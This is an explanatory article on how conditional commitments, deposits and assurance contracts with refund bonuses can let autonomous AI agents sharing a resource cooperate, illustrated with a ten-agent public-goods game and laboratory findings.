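# Unanimity-conditioned commitments and assurance contracts among autonomous AI agents

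## Why cooperation among many agents needs a commitment

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or company without asking for approval at each step. Agents with different owners often draw on the same resource. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an online service with a cap on requests, which many assistants use for many users. Each assistant can send as many requests as would help its own user, or hold back to keep the service responsive. When too many send freely, the service throttles traffic and everyone waits. The assistants do not know one another and have no channel for agreeing on a norm.

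Crawlers collecting training data for language models have already knocked small code-hosting sites offline by accident through the volume of their competing downloads, as Willis and colleagues note. GitHub, a much larger host, recorded 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times the figure of a year earlier. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, attributes the rise to coding agents. The shared resource can also be a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a test environment in which four to sixteen researchers each have an agent with a queue of overnight jobs, and the agents share an allowance of model usage too small to cover all the jobs. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such shared resources run out because an agent does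 best to make another call to the service whenever the call would advance its task, and no single agent has an incentive to conserve.

The owners might all prefer to have every agent hold back rather than have every agent scramble. One proposed remedy is for their agents to bind themselves to a rule of the form "I cooperate only if no one defects". A *conditional commitment* is a binding rule that fixes what an agent will do based on what others do or commit to do, and the all-or-nothing version is a *unanimity-conditioned commitment*. A close relative is the *assurance contract*, familiar from crowdfunding, in which a pledge binds only if enough others pledge by a deadline, and otherwise the money is returned. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer must "commit himself to a conditional choice", and Nigel Howard first studied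 such commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1971.

### Ten agents and a public good

Suppose that ten agents each hold one unit of a resource, such as money, computing time, or a block of requests that an agent could send or forgo. Each agent either keeps its unit (defects) or contributes it (cooperates). Every contributed unit gives 0.3 units to each of the ten agents, including the contributor. If *k* agents contribute, a contributor's net gain is 0.3*k* − 1 and a non-contributor's is 0.3*k*, compared with the case where everyone keeps their unit.

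| Contributors (*k*) | Each contributor nets | Each outsider gets | Total for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 2 | – | 20 |

The contributions produce a *public good*, which benefits every agent whether or not it contributed. Economists call this version linear because each further unit contributed adds the same benefit. An agent gives up 1 for each unit it contributes and gets 0.3 back, while the ten agents together receive 3. In a group of ten, any return between 0.1 and 1 per agent would produce the same conflict between individual and group interests. Below 0.1 the group would lose by contributing, and above 1 each agent would contribute unprompted.

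If *j* of the other nine agents contribute, an agent that keeps its unit gets 0.3*j*, while one that contributes gets 0.3(*j* + 1) − 1, or 0.3*j* − 0.7. Contributing lowers its payoff by 0.7 whatever *j* is, so keeping is its *dominant strategy*, the choice that is best whatever the others do. All ten agents therefore keep their units, and each gets 0. This outcome is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

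Universal contribution would leave each of them with 2. A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, and moving from universal defection to universal contribution is one. Moving from nine contributors to ten raises the total from 18 to 20, but it is not a Pareto improvement because the lone defector, a *free rider* on the other nine, falls from 2.7 to 2 and so has reason to object.

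A game with this structure is a *social dilemma*. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) credits the classic definition to Robyn Dawes, who in 1980 required that defection be strictly dominant and that everyone do better if all cooperate than if all defect. With two players, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Better information would not solve it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma already know everything relevant about the game, and each still has reason to defect whatever the other says or intends.

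### The stag hunt, where only confidence is missing

Oechssler defines a dilemma more broadly than Dawes does, as any game where contributions never hurt the other players and some equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than they could be. This includes the stag hunt. Dawes's narrower definition keeps the stag hunt separate from dilemmas, which is useful because the two problems call for different remedies.

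Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes a two-person game also known, after Amartya Sen, as the assurance game. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, but one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. If each expects the other to hunt stag, they will cooperate without enforcement. But a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects only 2 from stag, and so chooses hare. Stag is the better choice only when the hunter is more than 75 percent sure that the other will hunt it too. On larger groups, Skyrms cites David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people hardly can.

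An all-or-nothing commitment gives the ten agents a game of this second type. Each chooses whether to sign an agreement that requires all ten to contribute if all ten sign, and binds nobody if even one refuses. If the other nine sign, an agent gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. It can no longer get 2.7 by withholding its contribution while the other nine contribute. Everyone signing is therefore an equilibrium. So is everyone refusing, since a single signature among nine refusals changes nothing. Unlike Rousseau's hunter, a signer loses nothing if its partners refuse, provided that signing is free and the failed agreement leaves everyone at the old outcome.

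Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, build learning agents around the same rule. Each agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then commits to the joint plan or declines. The agents carry out the plan if all of them commit, and otherwise each acts as it likes. They prove that this makes mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and a better one for both players than mutual defection.

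Repetition can make the same change without any binding device. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. After each round, there is a 0.6 chance of another. Two players who cooperate until the other defects, then defect permanently, can each expect a total of 7.5. A player who always defects against someone using that strategy expects 7. Two permanent defectors expect 5 each, and a player who starts out cooperating with a permanent defector expects 4. Starting with cooperation is therefore the better strategy only if the other player does the same, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt.

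Sustaining cooperation by punishing defectors is much harder in large anonymous groups. Willis and colleagues model agents that see how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones. If an agent in the ten-agent game stops contributing to punish one defector, it lowers every other agent's payoff by 0.3, including those that cooperated.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose all ten agents announce that they will contribute, and all believe one another. Each then expects a payoff of 2 if it keeps its word and 2.7 if it breaks it. Krellner and Han (2023) argue in *Words are not Wind* that such promises should not be believed in the first place, because a player gains from the other's cooperation whether or not it intends to cooperate itself, and so has a motive to promise either way.

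Talk is more likely to help in a stag hunt, though this depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's version, a hare hunter gains nothing if the other player hunts stag, and so has no motive to mislead. In a version Oechssler gives, a hare hunter gets 6 if the other player hunts stag but only 4 if the other also hunts hare. A player who has already settled on hare would still want to persuade the other to hunt stag, so in theory the other should disregard what it says. The economist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990.

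Unlike a promise, a commitment comes with something that makes the agent carry it out. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" commitment devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change the payoffs of options. A deposit that an agent forfeits if it breaks its word is a soft device. Each of the ten agents would save 0.7 by breaking its word, so a deposit of one unit is more than enough. Reputation can also enforce a commitment when nobody holds a deposit. Krellner and Han study a model in which observers think badly of a defector only if the defector had publicly agreed to cooperate.

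The others must also know about the device. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. The stock example, which Leskelä also uses in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window has to make sure the other driver sees it. As in chicken, binding oneself can also be a way to bully. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* therefore treats the ability to commit as dual-use, since it can support extortion and brinkmanship as readily as treaties.

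### Four kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. One agent can make a *unilateral* commitment alone, whereas a *multilateral* commitment takes effect when several parties consent. An *unconditional* commitment fixes an action, and a *conditional* one makes the action depend on what others do or on some event.

In the simplest combination, a unilateral and unconditional commitment, one agent binds itself to contribute. In the ten-agent game, it ends up with −0.7 if nobody follows. The others have no reason to follow, because they benefit from its contribution either way and each would lower its own payoff by 0.7 by contributing. Even if nine agents commit, the tenth gets 2 if it contributes and 2.7 if it doesn't. Ten such commitments together would secure full cooperation, but every agent would rather be the one that did not commit. Zhu and colleagues, drawing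 on work by Ludovic Renou, state that no unconditional unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a commitment does work well in a stag hunt. Once one hunter is visibly committed to hunting the stag, the other joins because it gets 4 by doing so and 3 otherwise. Dafoe and colleagues mention the anchor tenant of a property development, whose early signature attracts the other tenants.

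A unilateral *conditional* commitment is stronger. If one of two prisoners can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, then on Skyrms's payoffs the other gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate. Among ten agents, one such commitment is not enough. If a single agent binds itself to contribute only if the other nine do, an unbound agent that defects loses the 0.3 the bound agent would have supplied. But it still collects 2.4 from the eight others, which is more than the 2 it would get if everyone contributed. With two bound agents, the defector gets 2.1. With three, it gets only 1.8, so it does better to contribute, as long as it expects the remaining unbound agents to contribute too.

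Most contracts are multilateral commitments. Krellner and Han illustrate the mechanism with wedding vows, where one partner's yes has no consequences if the other says no. Once everyone has consented, the duties may be unconditional or conditional. For example, ten firms might sign an agreement to cut their traffic whenever a shared service slows past a set threshold.

The kinds of commitment overlap. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a set of unilateral conditional commitments can be equivalent to a multilateral unconditional one. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states each commit to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. A unanimity-conditioned commitment can similarly be one contract with ten signatures or ten separate declarations. But if each declaration says that the agent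 will contribute only after it has seen the other nine contribute, nobody ever starts. Separate declarations therefore need an *activation rule*, which determines from all ten together which contributions are due.

### What changes when the agents are software

People have long made agreements of all these kinds, backed by courts and reputations. Software agents have some means that people lack, such as readable code, which theorists studied first. One program can read another's code and condition its behaviour on it, an arrangement known as program equilibrium, whereas nobody can inspect a human negotiator's intentions. Leskelä doubts that this carries over easily to present-day AI, because large learned systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Disclosing only the agent's strategy avoids some of this difficulty. Willis and colleagues have a language model describe a strategy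 in ordinary prose and then translate it into a short Python program. The model itself stays opaque, but developers can read, test and reject the program before it runs.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, observe that agents built on a few shared models increasingly act for many people. Leskelä suggests that agents that share modules may verify each other more easily. But agents are also easy to copy, so an owner who can run one can run twenty, and a condition that mentions "everyone" then needs a reliable list of who counts.

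Agents decide too quickly and too often for users to approve each action, so Willis and colleagues see the policy, set beforehand, as the natural thing for a person to oversee. A policy fixed in advance is already much of a commitment, but it lacks a guarantee that the owner will not quietly change it and a way for others to check.

Automatic escrow can supply both, at least for money. A *smart contract* is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules. In the basic use described in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), one agent writes the terms into a smart contract and deploys it, and the other agent can verify them there. For the ten agents, the program would collect one unit from each, spend the ten units on the public good if all arrive by the deadline, and return them otherwise. Escrow works less well for the rate-limited service, where contributing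 means not sending requests. A smart contract cannot check this unless a trusted source reports the traffic, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* identifies this dependence on outside information as the main limitation of smart contracts. It also notes that if a device works by altering the agent itself, the owner can escape it more simply by switching the agent off.

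## What it means to cooperate only if everyone does

"I cooperate only if no one defects" is too vague for a program to execute. A usable version for the ten agents might read, "Each of agents 1 to 10 will contribute one unit on Friday if all ten have signed this text by noon on Thursday. Otherwise, every signer will keep its unit." *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods* (Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues, 2022) analyses messages of this form, in which a player agrees to contribute a stated amount if all the other members send the same message, and nothing otherwise.

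The list of members has to be closed. An eleventh agent that shares in the public good without being on the list collects 3 from the ten contributions, and it doesn't breach the agreement by keeping its own unit. But if the agreement covered "every user of the service", any newcomer that failed to sign would cancel it. The agreement also has to define defection precisely enough to determine whether a member that contributes 0.9 of a unit has breached it. The deadline keeps members from waiting for one another indefinitely, and no signer can withdraw after it.

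The final clause, on what happens after a refusal, has more than one version. Gürdal and colleagues' basic version binds the signers to contribute nothing, while Zhu and colleagues' learning agents may act as they like. The two lead to the same result in the ten-agent game, because a free agent keeps its unit anyway. But a generous fallback can make refusing the better choice. If nine signers would each still contribute 0.8 of a unit after a refusal, the refuser would collect 2.16, more than the 2 it gets by signing. Signing is better for the agent only when the fallback contribution is below about 0.74.

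### Waiting for signatures or waiting for contributions

The Thursday text makes contributions depend on signatures, so its condition is *commitment-based*. A *performance-based* condition would make each agent's contribution depend on the others' contributions, so agent 1 would contribute if the other nine had contributed.

A commitment-based condition fails when a signature doesn't lead to a contribution. If all ten agents sign and one then keeps its unit, it free-rides on the other nine, which the agreement was meant to prevent. The agent may not have intended to default. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies in which agents built on language models promise things they have no means of doing in their deployment. It draws on the philosopher John Searle's account of promising, in which a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the act. An agent without access to its owner's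 funds can sign the Thursday text as easily as one with access, and a program that only counts signatures will count both.

An outside enforcer can close this gap, but to intervene correctly it has to know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises this difficulty for language-model agents that negotiate their own terms.

Performance-based conditions have the opposite weakness. If all ten agents wait for the others, nobody starts, and an agent that goes first may find that no one follows. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) study a more orderly sequence. Some players first announce contributions that depend on what others contribute later, the others then choose their contributions, and the announcers contribute what they promised. This works only if the announcers can bind themselves to keep their promises.

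Accidents also have different effects under the two conditions. Suppose a technical fault stops one agent's payment. Under the Thursday text, the other nine contribute anyway, and the group's total gain falls from 20 to 18. If each had waited for proof of the other nine payments, the total gain would be 0.

### The circle in "I will if you will"

Philosophers of shared action have asked whether mutually conditional commitments bind anyone to anything. *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* (Rachar 2023) sets out an objection by Abraham Roth. Suppose I have the intention to go for a walk only if you have it, and you have it only if I do. Then I intend to go if I intend to go, which leaves open whether either of us is going.

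Rachar accepts this argument against intentions that come into existence only when their condition holds. But a person can already have an intention with conditional content, namely to walk if the other intends likewise. Whether that intention becomes active depends on the other person. It has some force even before then, because the person who has it should not make the walk impossible. Similarly, an agent that signs on Wednesday has bound itself before it knows whether the others will sign, and should not spend its unit in the meantime.

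*How To Share An Intention* (Velleman 1997) takes up Margaret Gilbert's account, in which each person expresses a conditional commitment and "only when everyone has done similarly is anyone committed". Here "done similarly" means expressing the commitment, which each person can do alone. The Thursday text is therefore not circular, because each agent can sign without waiting for the others, and the count at noon settles whether all ten have signed.

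Commitments become circular again when their conditions refer to actions. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, consider two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who each commit to match the other's action. Mutual cooperation satisfies both commitments, and so does mutual defection. If one player commits to match and the other commits to do the opposite of the first, no outcome satisfies both. In their commercial example, two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, and no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

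An activation rule can remove the ambiguity between everyone cooperating and no one cooperating. In the mechanism of *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025), each agent *i* submits a function *cᵢ* that gives the most it will contribute for each possible pattern of the others' contributions, *a₋ᵢ*. A pattern *a* of everyone's contributions is feasible if no agent exceeds its own limit, meaning that *aᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ*(*a₋ᵢ*) for every *i*. The agents must then contribute the amounts in the largest feasible pattern.

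Each of the ten agents submits a function that equals 1 if the other nine each contribute a full unit and 0 otherwise. The only feasible outcomes are that everyone contributes or no one does, and the rule selects the first. If one agent instead submits 0 for every case, only the second is feasible. A program can find the selected outcome by assuming that all ten contribute, removing any agent whose condition fails, and rechecking the rest until nothing changes. If all ten have signed, it removes no one. If the program instead started with no one contributing and added agents whose conditions held, it would stop immediately with no contributions.

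A largest feasible pattern always exists because the mechanism accepts only functions in which an agent's limit never falls as others contribute more. Any two feasible patterns can be combined by having each agent make the larger of its two contributions. That contribution was within the agent's limit in one of the original patterns, and the others now contribute at least as much as they did there, so the limit has not fallen and the combined pattern is feasible. The same restriction excludes an agent that wants to do the opposite of everyone else.

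The same rule can resolve much longer loops of conditional promises. According to the same paper, six governments' concessions at the 1978 Bonn economic summit could have depended on one another in such a loop. The United States would cut oil imports if France cut tariffs, and France would do so if Germany stimulated growth. Germany's promise would have depended on British tariff cuts, Britain's on Japanese measures, Japan's growth promise on Canada, and Canada's on the United States. If each government had waited for the one it depended on to act first, none would have acted, but the largest consistent outcome includes all six promises. The rule can also handle agents that require different numbers of partners.

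### One good equilibrium among many

Full cooperation is an equilibrium because an agent that withdraws before the deadline lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. It cannot get 2.7, because that payoff requires exactly nine contributions, and no set of signatures produces that number.

A group of agents that withdraws together cannot make all its members better off either. If *m* of them contribute anyway, each of those contributors gets 0.3*m* − 1, which is below 2 unless all ten agents contribute. If none of them contributes, they all get 0. Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives joint deviations a *strong equilibrium*, and Gürdal and colleagues prove that all-or-nothing agreements have this property whenever full contribution benefits everyone.

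Like universal refusal, every combination in which two or more agents refuse is a bad equilibrium, because no single agent can change the result. The ten agents have 1,024 possible combinations of signing and refusing. Only the ten combinations with exactly one refusal are unstable, because the lone refuser would gain 2 by signing. The other 1,014 are equilibria, but only the one in which every agent signs leads to cooperation.

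There is still good reason to expect the agents to find it. Signing is *weakly dominant*, meaning an agent gets a higher payoff from signing than from refusing if everyone else signs, and the same payoff either way if anyone else refuses. This holds only if signing costs nothing, the fallback is no worse for a signer than for a refuser, and a refuser cannot expect the others to cooperate without it. If the other nine would regroup after a refusal and contribute anyway, the refuser would get a payoff of 2.7.

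Gürdal and colleagues tested such an agreement on 96 students in Istanbul, who played in fixed groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 points, and each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member of the group. The students decided whether to consent to an agreement and how much to contribute if it failed. When the agreement required all 20 points, ten of the twelve groups reached it in more than half the rounds. When it required only 10, five of twelve did. The smaller agreement earned each student 26 points a round, compared with 32 for full contribution. Some students refused the smaller agreement but offered more than 10 points on their own.

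The dominant strategy was to consent and to contribute nothing if the agreement failed. Only roughly 15 to 20 percent of students played it in the first round, but more than 50 percent did by the tenth. People evidently don't recognize weak dominance at first, though most groups in the full-contribution version cooperated long before everyone had worked it out.

### How much conditional commitments can achieve

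Kalai and colleagues give a general result for two players. They imagine a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate. The circularity doesn't arise because each lawyer responds to the other's type, not the other's eventual behaviour.

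The *commitment folk theorem* extends this to every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each such game, there is a set of voluntary commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible combination of average payoffs that is *individually rational*. A combination is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself when the other tries to minimize its payoff. The devices are voluntary in that a player can always ignore them and play the original game, and the other player's device cannot react to the action it chooses. The theorem is named after the folk theorem for repeated games, which covers the same set of payoffs, but here the players meet only once.

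In the proof, each player submits a proposed joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the players carry them out. If they differ, each player's fallback limits the other to no more than it could have guaranteed itself. The numbers are for plans that need a lottery. In one of the games Kalai and colleagues discuss, two players who fight get 2 each, but if only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. A fair draw over who gives way gives each player 5 on average. To make the draw, the players add their two numbers and use the part after the decimal point. Neither can bias the result as long as the other picks at random.

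The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that the devices can respond to one another, and that no player can escape its own device. If players have private information, they may also need devices that disclose it conditionally. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which such devices reach efficient outcomes that unconditional disclosure cannot. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not look natural in practice.

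They also extend the result to larger groups, provided that the remaining players can coordinate how they punish a deviator. The ten agents don't need to coordinate their punishment, because the harshest one available is to keep their units. The lowest payoff the others can force on an agent is 0, and any outcome that gives every agent more than 0 can be an equilibrium.

Some of those outcomes are poor. If four named agents commit to contribute only if all four of them do, each gets 0.2, while the other six contribute nothing and get 1.2 each. None of the four would gain by withdrawing, since it would then get 0, and none of the six would gain by contributing. The group's total is 8 instead of 20. Commitment devices make full cooperation possible, but the agents still have to settle on it. Kalai and colleagues think ordinary talk can do much to help them agree when binding contracts are available,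 because both sides want to sign the same contract.

### A deposit that makes signatures binding

The Thursday text still needs something to make its signers contribute on Friday. Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, propose a deposit for settings such as climate agreements, where no authority can collect fines from free riders. They had proved its main properties in a working paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007). With the ten agents it would run as follows:

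1. Each agent pays a deposit *d* into a neutral fund or declines, without knowing what the others are doing.
2. The fund announces who has paid.
3. If anyone declined, the fund returns all the deposits. The agents then play the ordinary game and keep their units.
4. If all ten paid, each agent decides whether to contribute. The fund returns the deposit of every agent that contributes its full share and keeps the deposit of every agent that contributes less.

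The last step determines how large the deposit has to be. Suppose all ten agents have paid the deposit *d* and *j* of the other nine contribute. An agent that contributes gets its deposit back and nets 0.3(*j* + 1) − 1. An agent that keeps its unit loses its deposit and nets 0.3*j* − *d*. Contributing is better exactly when *d* exceeds 0.7. In general, if a unit costs its contributor *a* and returns *b* to it, and each agent's share is *c* units, the deposit must exceed (*a* − *b*)*c*. With a deposit of 0.8, a lone defector nets 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9, less than the 2 it would get by contributing.

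Contributing is now dominant for an agent that has paid the deposit, and each agent can foresee this at the first step. If all the others pay, an agent gets 2 by paying and 0 by declining. If any of the others declines, an agent that paid gets its deposit back and loses nothing. Paying is therefore weakly dominant, as signing was. As before, any combination with at least two refusals is also an equilibrium.

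A small fee for running the fund changes this. Suppose the fund keeps 5 percent of each deposit of 0.8, or 0.04, whether or not the agreement succeeds. An agent that pays while another declines then loses 0.04. Gerber and Wichardt show that, with a small enough fee, only two equilibria remain, one in which everyone pays and one in which nobody does. The agents are in a stag hunt again, but paying is now worthwhile if an agent thinks there is more than a 2 percent chance that all the others will pay, compared with the 75 percent confidence that Skyrms's stag hunter needed.

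The deposit also ties up money, because an agent needs its contribution and its deposit at the same time, a total of at least 1.7 units. If each agent starts with only one unit, the group can commit to contributions of at most about 0.59 units each. Gerber and Wichardt suggest proceeding in stages if the public good allows it. After the first contributions, the fund returns each agent's deposit of about 0.41 units, which the agent can divide between a new contribution and a new deposit. Two rounds would bring each agent's total contribution to about 0.83 units.

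Someone also has to establish whether each agent contributed. An authority that imposes fines must prove that an agent failed to contribute, but with a deposit, the agent can be required to prove that it did. The fund then only has to resist demands to return forfeited deposits. This helps when contributions leave a clear record, but proof is harder when contributing means not sending requests.

### Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, treaties and vetoes

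The flexible lawyers behave much like players of *tit-for-tat*, who cooperate at first and then copy the other side's previous move. The harsher strategy in Skyrms's repeated game is *grim trigger*, in which a player responds to one defection by defecting in every later round. Both strategies need repeated play, because a player can respond to a defection only in the next round. In the ten-agent game, someone who defects against nine grim-trigger players gets 2.7 once and 0 in every later round, while someone who cooperates gets 2 in each round. Cooperating is the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least about 26 percent. A unanimity-conditioned commitment works even in a single round, because the other agents' contributions depend on the agent's signature before anyone has acted. However, it needs a binding device, while a grim-trigger player can simply carry out the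 strategy.

A treaty can contain a unanimity condition, such as a clause that it takes effect only once every party has ratified it, but the clause does not make anyone comply afterwards. Oechssler therefore has each country bind itself separately, perhaps through a national law that makes its own contribution depend on the others'. No central authority has to enforce the agreement, but each country needs a reliable way to bind itself. Dafoe and colleagues expect conditional commitments made by one party alone to be much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they bind the party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

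A refusal to sign resembles a veto because either lets one agent stop the plan. *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014) reports an experiment in which a binding vote that required unanimity produced significantly higher total contributions than individual voluntary decisions. But a veto blocks a decision for the whole group, whereas a refusal to sign only releases the other agents from their commitments. The others can still contribute, or draw up a new agreement without the refuser, and if the refuser expects this, it has less reason to sign the first one.

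## Assurance contracts and refund bonuses

The Thursday text suits ten agents that already know of one another. An assurance contract can coordinate agents that may not. An organiser announces a target, a deadline and the good it will produce, and a neutral party or a program holds the pledges in escrow. The organiser gets the money, and has to produce the good, only if the pledges reach the target in time. Otherwise every pledger gets a full refund. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use this kind of contract. According to the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, most projects on these sites fail, including many good ones.

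The target may be a sum of money or a number of pledges. If it is a pledge from every member, the contract is a unanimity-conditioned commitment that also involves cash. Organisers usually set a lower target because they seldom know who will take part, but this makes free riding possible again. Suppose the ten agents of the running example are offered a contract that takes effect with eight contributions. If exactly eight sign, each signer nets 1.4 and each of the two outsiders gets 2.4. An agent that expects eight others to sign stays out, because it gets 2.4 that way and would get only 1.7 by joining.

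### What a refund cures

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons for not contributing. Suppose a river is rising and a town needs a dike six feet high. A townsperson who helps while the others stay at home wastes effort worth 100. If the others do help and the dike gets built, a townsperson who helped gains 900, while one who stayed at home gains 950. Staying at home is better in both cases, so a townsperson might do it either from fear of wasting effort or from a wish to free-ride. People who would never knowingly free-ride might still let the town flood if each doubted that the others would help.

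If the mayor promises to start work only if enough people gather at the town hall, nobody can lose 100 any more, but an idler still gets an extra 50. The mayor can remove that advantage too by requiring the whole town to agree, as the Thursday text requires of its ten agents.

In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman worked out the theory of the refund for contributors who can pledge any amount. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) describe Bagnoli and Lipman's proposal as a fund-raising strategy that returns all the money if contributions fall short of the threshold. Li, Liu and Swallow (2021) restate the two main results in *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*. Let the good cost *C*, let it be worth *vᵢ* to person *i*, and let *bᵢ* be that person's pledge.

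- The good is produced in equilibrium whenever the pledges add up to exactly *C* and nobody pledges more than the good is worth to them.
- It is not produced in equilibrium whenever the pledges total less than *C* and nobody can close the gap alone without overpaying, so that *vₖ* plus the other people's pledges is at most *C* for every person *k*.

Suppose ten people each value a good at 100, and the good costs 800. It is an equilibrium for everyone to pledge 80, but also for eight people to pledge 100 while the other two free ride by pledging nothing. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to pledge nothing, or for everyone to pledge 77. With pledges of 77, the group is only 30 short, but anyone who filled the gap would pay 107 for something worth 100.

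A refund ensures that people don't lose their money if a pledge fails, but it gives them no reason to think that others will pledge. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) found that people contributed only slightly more on average when a failed appeal returned their money automatically than when they could not get it back. The possibility of a refund also led more risk-tolerant participants to give less relative to risk-averse ones.

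### Paying people whose pledge fails

Tabarrok's remedy is to pay pledgers a bonus when the contract fails. An entrepreneur offers a contract to each of *N* agents. If at least *K* agents accept, each of them pays *S* and the entrepreneur produces the good. If fewer accept, the entrepreneur pays each agent that accepted a refund bonus, *F*. Tabarrok called this a *dominant assurance contract*.

In his later example, from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*, the good is again worth 100 to each of ten people and costs 800. The price is 80, the bonus is 5, and all ten must pledge. The middle columns of the table below show one agent's payoff in this contract. The last two columns show the payoff when only eight pledges are required, assuming the good costs 640, since eight payments of 80 would not cover 800.

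| Other agents that pledge | Ten required: pledge | Ten required: stay out | Eight required: pledge | Eight required: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 9 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

When the contract requires all ten, pledging yields more in every row, so it is strictly dominant. Without the bonus, the 5s would be 0s and pledging would be only weakly dominant, like signing the Thursday text. With the bonus, an agent that is sure the contract will fail pledges to collect 5, and when every agent reasons this way, the contract succeeds.

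The sponsor then pays no bonuses. Tabarrok compares this with deposit insurance, where the insurer prevents bank runs by promising money it never has to pay. In theory, any bonus above zero is enough if it makes up for the effort of pledging. For the ten agents in the running example, a bonus of 0.01 would make signing strictly better than refusing, and the sponsor could lose at most 0.09.

Tabarrok also argues that a profit-seeking entrepreneur would require everyone to accept and set the price just below what the good is worth to each person. In the example, the entrepreneur would charge almost 100 and keep nearly all of the surplus of 200. The entrepreneur would produce the good exactly when its total value exceeds its cost. Because making an offer is cheap, Tabarrok expects rivals to push the price down towards an equal share of the cost, here 80.

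An agent that stays out collects no bonus, so no agent can profit by sabotaging the contract alone. But a group can profit if one agent agrees to stay out and the other nine share their bonuses with it. With a bonus of 5, the nine collect 45, far less than the 200 that all ten gain together from the good. If the bonus is above about 22, the ten gain more by making the contract fail.

### When eight out of ten are enough

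With a threshold of eight, pledging is no longer a dominant strategy, because in the last two rows of the table an agent gets 100 by staying out and only 20 by pledging. Tabarrok proves that, as long as the good is worth more to each agent than the price, exactly *K* agents accept in every equilibrium in which agents do not randomise, and the entrepreneur produces the good. None of the eight pledgers can withdraw without losing the good, and neither outsider would gain by joining. Universal refusal would also be an equilibrium if the bonus were zero, but the bonus rules it out because any agent could collect 5 by pledging alone.

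The good gets produced, but there are 45 ways to choose the eight agents who pledge, and every agent would prefer to be one of the two left out. Tabarrok's theorem does not explain how the agents settle which eight pledge. The problem is acute for software, because nothing distinguishes ten copies of one program with the same information. Suppose each copy pledges with the same probability, chosen so that pledging and staying out have the same expected payoff. Without a bonus, each copy pledges 48 percent of the time, and the group reaches eight pledges in about 4 percent of attempts. A bonus of 5 raises the success rate to 21 percent, and even a bonus of 20 raises it to only 39 percent.

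Buying up land for a single project has this structure when the buyer needs several plots but not all of them. Each owner would rather hold out for more while the others sell. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises a laboratory test by Tabarrok, Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. In each round, owners decided whether to accept an offer that took effect only if enough of them accepted. Owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if the sale fell through. By the second half of the sessions, total sales were 35 percent higher with the bonus than without it, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

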